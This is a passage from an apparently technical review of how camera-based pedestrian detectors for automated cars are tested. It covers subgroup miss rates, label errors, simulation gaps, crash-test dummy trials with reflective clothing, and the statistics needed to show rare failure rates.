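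Size is a likely reason detectors miss children more often, since children fill smaller boxes and detectors miss more of those. The study did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image, so it can't rule out that detectors also learn too little from the few children in their training data. The night figure for children is uncertain because the one collection recorded entirely at night contains only 68 children.

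Overall, the detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly more often than people with darker skin, by 0.44 points. Three of the four general detectors had a significant gap in the same direction, from 2.2 to 3.9 points. These results come from one collection with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so they are weak evidence about how skin tone affects detection elsewhere. The detectors missed women no more often than men by day, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often. A test that reported results by sex and by lighting separately would not have shown this difference.

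Li and colleagues could not count false alarms for each group, so their miss rates are weak evidence of which detector is best. Their comparison between groups is more reliable because they ran each detector at the same setting for children and adults.

### Faulty labels

Wrong labels distort test scores. Suppose that 20 of the 500 "pedestrians" in a test set are statues or people on posters. A perfect detector ignores them and scores 96% recall, while a detector that finds all the real pedestrians but also mistakes the statues and posters for people scores 100%. If annotators overlook real people instead, correct detections of those people are counted as false alarms.

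Labels for the conditions can also be unreliable. In the study by Li and colleagues, two annotators and an arbitrator could not settle whether it was raining in 1,856 of the 5,933 images, almost a third. A claim that a system is safe in rain depends on people being able to tell which images belong in the rain test.

Errors in training labels can harm a model in ways that testing on held-out images doesn't reveal. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use some feature that distinguishes that image, and that feature can be an irrelevant detail. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when data are noisy and contain such nuisance features, models with higher held-out accuracy can do worse on shifted data, the reverse of the usual pattern. They prove a lower bound on the error of a simple linear classifier on shifted data. How often label errors have this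 effect in working pedestrian detectors is unknown.

### Equal scores, different models

Even with sound labels, a held-out score may not distinguish between models that behave differently on new scenes. Training starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so it can produce many different networks that fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the data and the training procedure do not determine how the model will behave on other data.

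Researchers trained ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but 2.4 points on pixelated images, where accuracy averaged around 19.7%. Two networks with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy could therefore easily differ by five points on pixelated images, and their ImageNet accuracy was almost no help in predicting which would do better. Any two of the networks disagreed on 25% of ImageNet pictures in the categories shared with ObjectNet, and on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

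In a medical example closer to an installed system, the group fine-tuned ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between scores and actual frequencies) on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. A threshold that gave both versions the same miss rate on familiar cameras could therefore give them different miss rates on a new camera.

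Shortcut learning and underspecification have different effects when a model is retrained. If a shortcut raises held-out accuracy, every well-trained version will tend to adopt it, but with underspecification, each version may fail differently. Developers who retrain a detector and confirm only that its usual score is unchanged may have replaced known weaknesses with unknown ones.

### When held-out scores do predict

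There is a good case that held-out testing is more useful than all this suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. When they plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points in many cases lay almost on a straight line. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For 162 models on satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing world region, it accounted for 98.4%.

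The line usually lies well below equality. Recht and colleagues fitted this one for ImageNet:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 80% on the old images should therefore score about 69% on the new ones. Developers can use such a line to pick the better of two models. Once they have measured several other models on the new scenes, they can also use it to forecast a model's score. They can't know the slope or the size of the drop before taking those measurements.

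The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can break down. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples, using slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new slides. The relation also broke down under some kinds of artificial noise. For photographs from new wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 among models with prior training on ImageNet and 0.536 among models without it.

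The fifty ResNets fit this pattern better than they first appear to. A line drawn through models with accuracies from 21% to 83% can be very accurate but still not help rank fifty networks whose accuracies are within a fraction of a point of one another. Safety decisions often involve choosing between models this close. Miller and colleagues also studied mainly classifiers, and the pedestrian detectors above changed rank between Los Angeles and Europe. A better held-out score is a reason to prefer a model when the difference is large and the shift resembles one where the line has held, but it does not establish the miss rate in a new place.

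### Large pre-trained models

Training on much larger and more varied image collections narrows the gaps. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a classifier first trained on 300 million images. It scored 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice ResNet-50's figure, and 55.5% on pixelated images, where ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Both scores were still more than 30 points below BiT's 86.2% on ImageNet.

Newer open-vocabulary detectors take the names of objects as text, so an operator can ask for "wheelchair" or "fallen tree" without retraining the detector. This eases the problem of the fixed class list, although someone must still think to name the object. It helps much less when the image is poor. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, on COCO images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Performance declined steadily for nearly all of them, and average precision approached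 zero under heavy pixelation and several kinds of noise.

*FACTOR* (2026) offers an explanation from work on Grounding DINO, another detector of this type. The model compares numerical representations of image regions with those of words. Fog or blur changes the representation of a region showing a pedestrian, but the representation of the word "pedestrian" stays fixed, so the two no longer match. Both studies propose adjusting the system during use to the images it receives. The adjustments in *VLOD-TTA* helped substantially under moderate corruption, but Grounding DINO still reached an average precision of only 20.6 on out-of-focus images. Adjustment during use also complicates a safety case, because the system may no longer behave on the road as it did when it passed the test.

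Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two of them further on examples where a misleading cue points to the wrong answer. Both got better at handling misleading cues, even kinds absent from the extra training, but became less accurate on ordinary images. *Robust Onion* (2026) describes the effect of bad weather and noise on such models as largely unexplored. The evidence so far supports using large pre-trained models as a better starting point, provided they undergo the same tests in each operating condition as any other detector.

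### Deliberate deception

Camouflage and other deliberate alterations differ from weather because someone chooses them to make the system fail. The average miss rate on ordinary scenes does not limit the miss rate against such a person, who can find rare failures and reproduce them.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested physical deceptions against conventional detectors, open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models small enough to run on board a vehicle. It compared results on the scenes the deceptions were designed for with results on driving scenes from Waymo. On the Waymo scenes, the deceptions succeeded more often against some models and less often against others, so unfamiliar surroundings did not reliably protect the models.

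The kind of failure also changed for some models. In the original scenes, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B failed mostly by omission, returning nothing. Its omission rate fell from 56.7% on those scenes to 4.6% on Waymo, and the larger Grounding DINO model's rate fell from 29.9% to 1.4%. Their overall failure rates fell much less, so wrong answers had replaced many of the missing ones. The conventional detectors still failed mainly by omission, as did YOLO-World, the most robust of the open-vocabulary models.

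The study treats omission as safer than a confident wrong answer because an omission is visible. That is true if another sensor, such as radar, detects the object the camera system missed, since the disagreement can trigger a cautious response. But a car that brakes only when the camera system reports a pedestrian will not brake if the system misses one. A confident wrong answer is harder to catch in either design, and a test that counts only how often a deception makes the system miss an object would not record it.

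## Testing with selected, simulated and staged scenes

A random sample of recorded driving consists mostly of easy scenes. The street images that Li and colleagues collected, for example, included hardly any fog or snow. To test a detector in uncommon conditions, testers have to select scenes deliberately, build them in a simulator or stage them on a track.

### Choosing scenes by their factors

Testers first list the factors in the operating conditions that could plausibly change the result. For a pedestrian detector, six factors might be light, weather, distance, posture, background and how much of the body is hidden. Testers then divide each factor into values, such as day, dusk, lit night and unlit night for light. With four values each, six factors give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and each additional four-value factor quadruples the total. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers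 on Rare Subgroups* (2023) describes operating conditions as a product of factors in this way.

Factors can also depend on one another. For example, heavy snowfall rules out a dry road. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), simple tree-shaped lists can't express this complexity well. More testers now use ontologies, which formally describe things and the relations between them.

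Few teams can test every combination, so many use a method from software testing, where faults often depend on only one or two settings. In pairwise coverage, every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Six factors with four values each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 240. Each scene contains 15 of these combinations, so a small set of well-chosen scenes can include them all.

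| What the test includes | Combinations to include | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 240 | about 20 |
| Every three values together | 1,280 | at least 64 |
| All six factors together | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Suppose a detector fails only when an unlit night, rain and a crouching posture coincide. Each scene contains 20 combinations of three values, so 20 scenes cover at most 400 of the 1,280 possible combinations, or 31%. A pairwise test would therefore probably miss this failure, even though the detector would fail in one of every 64 possible scenes. The SMIRK team's 25 braking scenarios, which covered every pair of settings, had the same weakness.

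*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses combinatorial coverage to select test images that are harder for a model. The method needs only descriptions of the images, so an outside tester can apply it without access to the model. The demonstration used handwritten digits, which vary far less than street scenes.

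To measure how often a detector fails in a given condition, testers need many images in each slice, the part of the test set that shares a condition or combination of conditions. If they spread 4,096 images evenly over the six factors, each single value has 1,024 images, each pair of values 256, each set of three 64, and each full combination only one. A results table should therefore give the number of images in each slice next to its recall. This balanced set contains as many foggy scenes as clear ones, so testers must reweight the slices, as in the earlier example of day and night, before using the average as a forecast.

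### Scenarios, searches and synthetic images

Unlike a photograph, which tests a detector at one instant, a scenario describes a whole encounter, including the road, the weather, the people and vehicles present, and how they move over time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, lists several ways to produce scenarios. Testers can write them by hand, vary parameters such as walking speed, or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports. A simulator can then run a dangerous scenario thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. It can also update the camera's view as the car brakes.

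Varying a simulated scene at random wastes many runs. If a child steps out from behind a van, most combinations of car speed, walking speed and timing end harmlessly. A search program instead measures how close each run came to a failure, for example by the smallest gap between car and child. It keeps the closest runs, changes them slightly and tries again. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) applied a search to rendered images to test systems that describe the inside of a car, and found substantially more failures than random exploration did.

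To estimate a failure rate, testers have to sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur. The share of failing runs in a search can't be used as that rate. If a search produces 300 failures in 1,000 runs, all 300 may lie in one small part of the parameter range that drivers almost never encounter.

Synthetic images can fill slices that have too few photographs. *Identification of Systematic Errors* inserts an object class and a value for each factor into a sentence template, then gives the sentence to a text-to-image model. The same class and values serve as the image's labels, provided that the model draws what the sentence describes. Editing a real photograph gives a cleaner comparison. If a tester changes only the colour of a coat and the detector then misses the person, the edit caused the miss. But both editing and generating can leave traces that no camera would record, and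 a model trained on few images of road workers will probably draw their clothing badly.

### When a simulated result counts as evidence

Lambertenghi and Weissl's review distinguishes two ways in which simulation misleads testers. If simulated scenes are easier than real ones, the test misses failures that occur on the road, which gives testers false confidence. Rendering flaws cause false alarms, and engineers then spend time on faults that occur only in the simulator. To check for either problem, testers need to run the same detector on pairs of real and simulated scenes that match in layout, camera position and light.

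A simulator should produce a failure rate similar to the real one, but the failures should also occur in the same scenes. Suppose that a detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of 100 real scenes and in 10 of the 100 simulated copies. If it misses the same ten, the simulation has identified every scene in which the detector fails. If the misses are unrelated, only about one scene will appear in both groups, and the simulation has predicted the failure rate but not which scenes cause failures. The results would still agree on about 82 of the 100 pairs, because the detector finds most pedestrians in both the real and simulated scenes.

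The in-car study compared results on real and rendered images by recreating 53 of its rendered scenes in a real vehicle. The results agreed for 89% of the features compared. A system that got 94% of features right in both settings would reach the same figure even if its errors in one were unrelated to its errors in the other, so the agreement rate alone is weak support for the simulator. Differences between the two sets of images also affected results. For example, the system could overlook a black seat belt in a rendered image because the belt blended into similar colours.

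A detector may fail on a real scene and its simulated version for different reasons. It might miss the real pedestrian because rain blurs the outline, and miss the simulated one because the rendered coat has an unfamiliar texture. More training on rendered coats would then fix only the simulated failure.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, propose a way to compare causes. For each image, a program looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts the system's output by a set amount. The regions that it has to change most form a map of the evidence behind the output. The program averages each map down to a grid of 16 × 16 cells and compares the maps for the real and synthetic images:

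mismatch = average over all cells of (value in real map − value in synthetic map)²

To check the measure, the team trained two copies of a steering model. One learned to follow a small patch in the corner of the image whose brightness encoded the steering angle, while the other had to keep using the road. On 60 test frames, the two copies' outputs matched the original model's equally well. But the measure showed a mismatch with the original that was 2.1 times as large for the copy that followed the patch as for the other copy, so it detected a difference in reasoning that was not visible in the outputs.

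Safaei and colleagues took 96 real street images and had ten image generators each produce a synthetic counterpart of every one. They ran three systems on the real and synthetic images, one predicting the steering angle, one the drivable area and one the lane markings. Whether a system's outputs agreed on a pair of images barely predicted whether it had relied on the same evidence in both. The rank correlations between output agreement and evidence mismatch were +0.22, −0.14 and −0.09. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons, the image and the output looked acceptable although the system had relied on different evidence. On average, the systems relied less on poles, traffic lights and vegetation in the synthetic images.

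Visual quality was a poor guide too. The drivable areas that the system marked in the real and synthetic images had an average overlap of 0.38 for the generator whose images came closest to their intended targets, and 0.58 for a generator whose images had visibly failed.

These results cover three scenes and no pedestrian detector. When the team recomputed the maps with a second method, the results agreed well with the first for drivable area but only weakly for steering and lane markings. The measure is therefore better for flagging suspicious scenes than for certifying a simulator. Safaei and colleagues recommend using it to identify mismatches that can disqualify simulated evidence, while recognizing that a match removes only one reason to doubt that evidence.

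Other researchers have compared how a whole vehicle behaves. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small robotic car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the same scenarios in pure simulation and in two hybrid forms. In one, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the team inserted virtual objects into the real car's camera and depth images.

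Failures often differed between the four forms. Errors in the simulated sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than errors in its simulated motion did. Mixed reality came closest to the real runs and was the only form to reproduce real failures. Because the obstacles stood still and the car was a scale model, the experiment is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how large the gap would be on a public road.

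Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged a simulator by its purpose, since one good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They also described compressing networks to fit the vehicle's computer. The compressed network is a different detector from the one they tested, so they repeat the simulations afterward.

Researchers have worked more on narrowing the gap between simulation and reality than on studying its consequences. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and Weissl's review, 76% try to reduce the gap. Only 61 report measures from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A team that uses only one category can show that its images have become more realistic, but not that its test results have become more reliable.

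### Staging an encounter on a track

Physical trials use the real car, with its own camera, computer and brakes. They can end in a collision, so testers use a dummy in place of a person. The American Automobile Association (AAA) describes a typical set-up in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The dummy is 180 cm tall, with the build of an average adult man and moving limbs. A low robotic platform carries it across the road at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 40 km/h. The platform receives the car's position by radio and times the crossing so that the middle of the bumper would hit the dummy if the car did not brake. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h.

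This precision makes runs comparable, but the results apply to people only if the detector responds to the dummy as it would to a person. Manufacturers follow specifications intended to make the dummy look like a person to cameras and other sensors, but a dummy on a platform has one build and one gait, and it never hesitates or turns back. A detector might recognise the dummy more easily than a person, or fail to recognise it where it would have recognised a person. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than absolute results, because the dummy's artificial features stay the same when only its clothes or the lighting change.

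### The reflective-clothing experiment

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made such a comparison. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars at night: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits, under street lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux. American federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

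Kidd and Spivey tested each car in 24 conditions with low-beam headlights, combining two directions, three light levels and four outfits, and in two conditions with high beams, black clothing and no street lighting. They ran each car up to three times per condition and stopped early when the outcome was clear. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Forester in 2% of 53.

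IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each outfit. These are the results with low beams, in per cent, at 0, 10 and 20 lux:

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 / 9 / 39 | 30 / 31 / 84 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 58 / 62 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
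| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 82 / 100 |
| White | 0 / 95 / 62 | 38 / 33 / 32 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The strips help human drivers because they show the movement of a walking body. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy wearing them, although both slowed for the same dummy in plain black under some of the same lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the detectors may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole person, but the experiment didn't examine the software. The Forester's results show that a production car could handle nearly every condition.

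The factors also interact, so testing them one at a time would have given the wrong answer. More street lighting helped the CR-V when the dummy wore black but not when it wore the jacket. For the same car, white clothing made no difference in darkness but a very large difference at 10 lux.

The collision rates apply to this mixture of conditions and shouldn't be expected on the road. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests because they had so few runs and only three cars. They also put the strips on black clothes, while road workers usually wear them on fluorescent fabric, so they did not measure the effect of real safety clothing.

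AAA addressed that question with four newer cars and a dummy in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. This table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, safety clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, safety clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
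| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with safety clothes. Safety clothing looks slightly helpful overall, but the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs with it. With so few runs, that could be chance. If clothing had no effect on the Accord, both of its successes would still have fallen among the ordinary-clothes runs about 22% of the time. The CR-V's failures with reflective clothing make chance a less likely explanation, though the two Hondas are different models.

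AAA's records also show why testers should look at how a car avoided a collision. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Model 3 never applied its emergency brakes. It avoided the dummy three times only because the test driver, following the procedure, lifted off the accelerator after the warning and the electric motor slowed the car. The car would not have slowed this way if the driver had ignored the warning.

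### Conditions that nobody listed

Before the clothing experiment, IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" for pedestrian braking at night and the Forester "superior", which is the higher rating. The dummies in that standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V's rating was sound evidence about that outfit, but the test did not vary clothing, so it could not reveal the car's trouble with reflective material.

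Selected images, simulations and staged trials test only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The six factors listed earlier, for example, leave out clothing. Adding four outfits as a seventh factor raises the number of combinations from 4,096 to 16,384, so a test that covered all the original combinations in a single outfit would have covered only a quarter of the new total. The testers could still truthfully report complete coverage of their own list. A search program has the same limit, since it can vary only the parameters that the simulator offers.

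Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, describe the same problem in defence procurement, where testers can overlook critical scenarios and controlled trials can omit the complications of real operations. They propose combining evidence from models, simulations and live trials throughout development. Combining them helps when one kind of test includes a factor that another omits, but not when all of them are based on the same list of factors. Crash reports, recordings from ordinary use and roadside workers can suggest missing factors. Unscripted driving can reveal others that nobody has suggested, although finding rare ones may require driving impractically long distances.

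### Wearing out a test

A test also loses value when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 93%, and tests them all on the same 500 pedestrians. Chance moves each score by about one percentage point. If the versions' misses are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 95%, and the team will report an improvement that doesn't exist. In practice, the versions will miss many of the same people, which makes the effect smaller. The effect is larger on small slices of the test set, where chance moves the scores further.

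A test becomes less useful still when developers can see the individual failures. They can add similar training images until those failures disappear, and the score then measures how well they fixed the known cases. Staged trials are vulnerable to the same problem because the dummy and the procedure are public, and ratings and legally required braking tests give carmakers a strong reason to pass. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed dummy specifications may encourage carmakers to design narrowly for the test, and they recommend more varied clothing. Their experiment doesn't show that any carmaker has done this.

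Recht and colleagues found little sign that reuse had damaged the ImageNet test set, but that set was large and researchers mostly compared overall scores on it. Reuse can much more easily damage a safety test with only a few dozen images in its most important slice. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the final images away from the developers, limiting how often anyone runs the test, and replacing any scene that has led to a change in the detector.

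## How much testing a rare failure requires

In the AAA trials, the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five night runs when it wore ordinary clothes. A car that hits the dummy in 45% of such runs would still complete five without a collision about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successful runs can't rule out a high collision rate. The number of trials testers need depends on how rare the failure has to be and on what counts as a trial.

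### The bound for zero failures

Suppose that every encounter has the same unknown probability p of failure and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If they allow for one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

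(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is np ≈ 4.74, so the test needs about 47,000 encounters. Testers should choose the rule before they start. If they plan for 30,000 encounters and extend the test to 47,000 only when a failure occurs, a system whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular system is safe. The test can also reject a system that meets the requirement. A system that fails once in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would have to fail no more than about once in 585,000 encounters.

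The bound holds only if the test encounters are a random sample of those the system meets in use, so scenes chosen for difficulty or coverage don't qualify. Testers also have to recognise every failure. Salako and Muhammad point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. To count false alarms, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their model of the traffic.

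### Why frames are not trials

A camera can record 30,000 frames in under an hour, but misses tend to persist from one frame to the next because neighbouring frames are almost identical. *Pack and Detect* (2018) reports that the areas containing objects in consecutive frames had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 94.4% across 555 videos.

Statisticians measure this persistence with a within-encounter correlation ρ. It is 0 if frames from one encounter are no more alike in outcome than frames from different ones, and 1 if all frames in an encounter have the same outcome. With m frames per encounter, correlation multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

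design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. Take 100,000 frames without a miss, from 500 encounters of 200 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5:

design effect = 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5

effective sample = 100,000 / 100.5 ≈ 995

upper limit ≈ 3 / 995 ≈ 0.3%

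Treating the frames as independent would give 0.003%, which is a hundred times too low. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) warns of the same overconfidence in fluid simulations, where each value also depends on the ones before it. A faster camera that recorded 2,000 frames per encounter, with the same correlation, would still give an effective sample of only about 1,000.

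A test without failures gives no information about ρ, because every outcome is the same, so testers have to take its value from other data. They can avoid needing ρ by counting encounters. The same test contains 500 encounters without a failure, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.6% per encounter.

When a test does contain failures, analysts can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) draws whole videos at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and recalculates the score for each draw. Drawing whole videos keeps each video's frames together, so the spread of the scores accounts for the similarity between those frames. Resampling doesn't help when a test contains no failures, because every draw would contain none either.

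Encounters can be correlated too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several causes: the conditions that trigger a failure may persist, the surroundings may become steadily more demanding, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state. If the 500 encounters came from 25 drives of 20 each, with a correlation of 0.2 within a drive, the design effect would be 4.8, which would reduce the effective sample to 104 encounters and raise the limit to 2.9%. Testers therefore learn more from many short drives on different days and routes than from a few long ones.

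### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound is Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. With R as the probability of completing a mile without a death and C as the confidence level:

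n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

They also calculated the distance needed for less severe events and for more demanding claims, all with 95% confidence:

| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
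| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileage in the last row, a car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing. If it were only 5% safer, showing the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no deaths occur, that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the car doesn't change and that the miles resemble ordinary American driving. Kalra and Paddock describe their figures as optimistic because they treat the human death rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

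A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take six weeks. A large fleet could therefore cover the distance, but the public would be exposed to the risk before anyone had measured it, because crash records from cars in service can supply this evidence only after release.

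### Testing dangerous scenes more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by drawing dangerous scenes more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Each failure gets a weight:

weight = probability of the scene in use / probability of the scene in the test

Suppose a detector fails in 10% of encounters with a child on an unlit road, these make up 0.1% of all encounters, and it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random encounters would probably contain no failures. If testers instead simulate 1,000 encounters and make half of them the dangerous kind, they can expect about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

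The testers need to know how often such encounters occur. If they make up 0.3% of encounters rather than 0.1%, the true failure rate is three times the estimate. The testers also need evidence that failures in other encounters are negligible. The 500 ordinary encounters in the test show only that the failure rate there is below about 0.6%, which is sixty times the rate they want to establish. In their review of earlier work, Salako and Muhammad say that methods like this typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed information.

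Kalra and Paddock also suggest accelerated testing, in which engineers run a part under harsher conditions than it will meet in use, such as greater heat or vibration, and predict its normal life from a known relation between stress and wear. This may work for a camera housing or a connector. But no comparable law converts a detector's miss rate in dense fog into its miss rate on a clear day, and it is often unclear which conditions are harsher. In the IIHS clothing experiment, for example, the Mazda slowed slightly more for a dummy dressed in white in complete darkness than for one under the recommended street lighting.

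### Using confidence gained before the test

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes how likely assessors considered each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Assessors rarely have grounds for a complete prior, but when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior they choose.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. It then considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the claim. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts the stated confidence θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p:

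confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question, with a goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. The last column below applies the same formula to a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters and a goal of 1 in a million.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death | Encounters without a failure |
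|---|---|---|
| Not used (zero-failure bound) | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |

The saving comes entirely from the 90% confidence, which assessors have to justify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that the method could make testing feasible where confidence is already fairly high. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a separate safety subsystem, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. That confidence is much harder to justify for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because assessors would need to be 90% sure that the network is a hundred times better than the claim requires.

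A single failure can undo this reduction in testing. Salako and Muhammad analysed a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, one miss counts as proof that this monitor isn't good, and no number of later successes restores 95% confidence. If the assessor can argue that even good monitors make both errors at some tiny rate, later successes can restore confidence, but slowly. In one example, a monitor that failed after about 900 billion correct decisions needed roughly 10 trillion more. An analysis that didn't distinguish misses from false alarms required only about a thousandth as many, so logs that record only "failure" can make a system look much safer than the evidence supports.

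Doubt about whether test results are independent weakens the method further. Salako and Zhao found that if assessors start with too little confidence, even favourable results eventually reduce it. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, or that successes come in long runs and the testers haven't yet met the conditions that cause failures.

### Estimates for each situation

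All the calculations so far use a single failure rate for all conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record for each. The estimate for a situation starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which have little influence once real observations accumulate:

estimated recall = (people found + 1) / (people labelled + 2)

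The method then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. If an observation could have come from either rain or dry weather, the method divides it between the two in proportion to their probabilities.

Herd and colleagues tested a current detector, YOLOv12, on street images from a large American driving dataset. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
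|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

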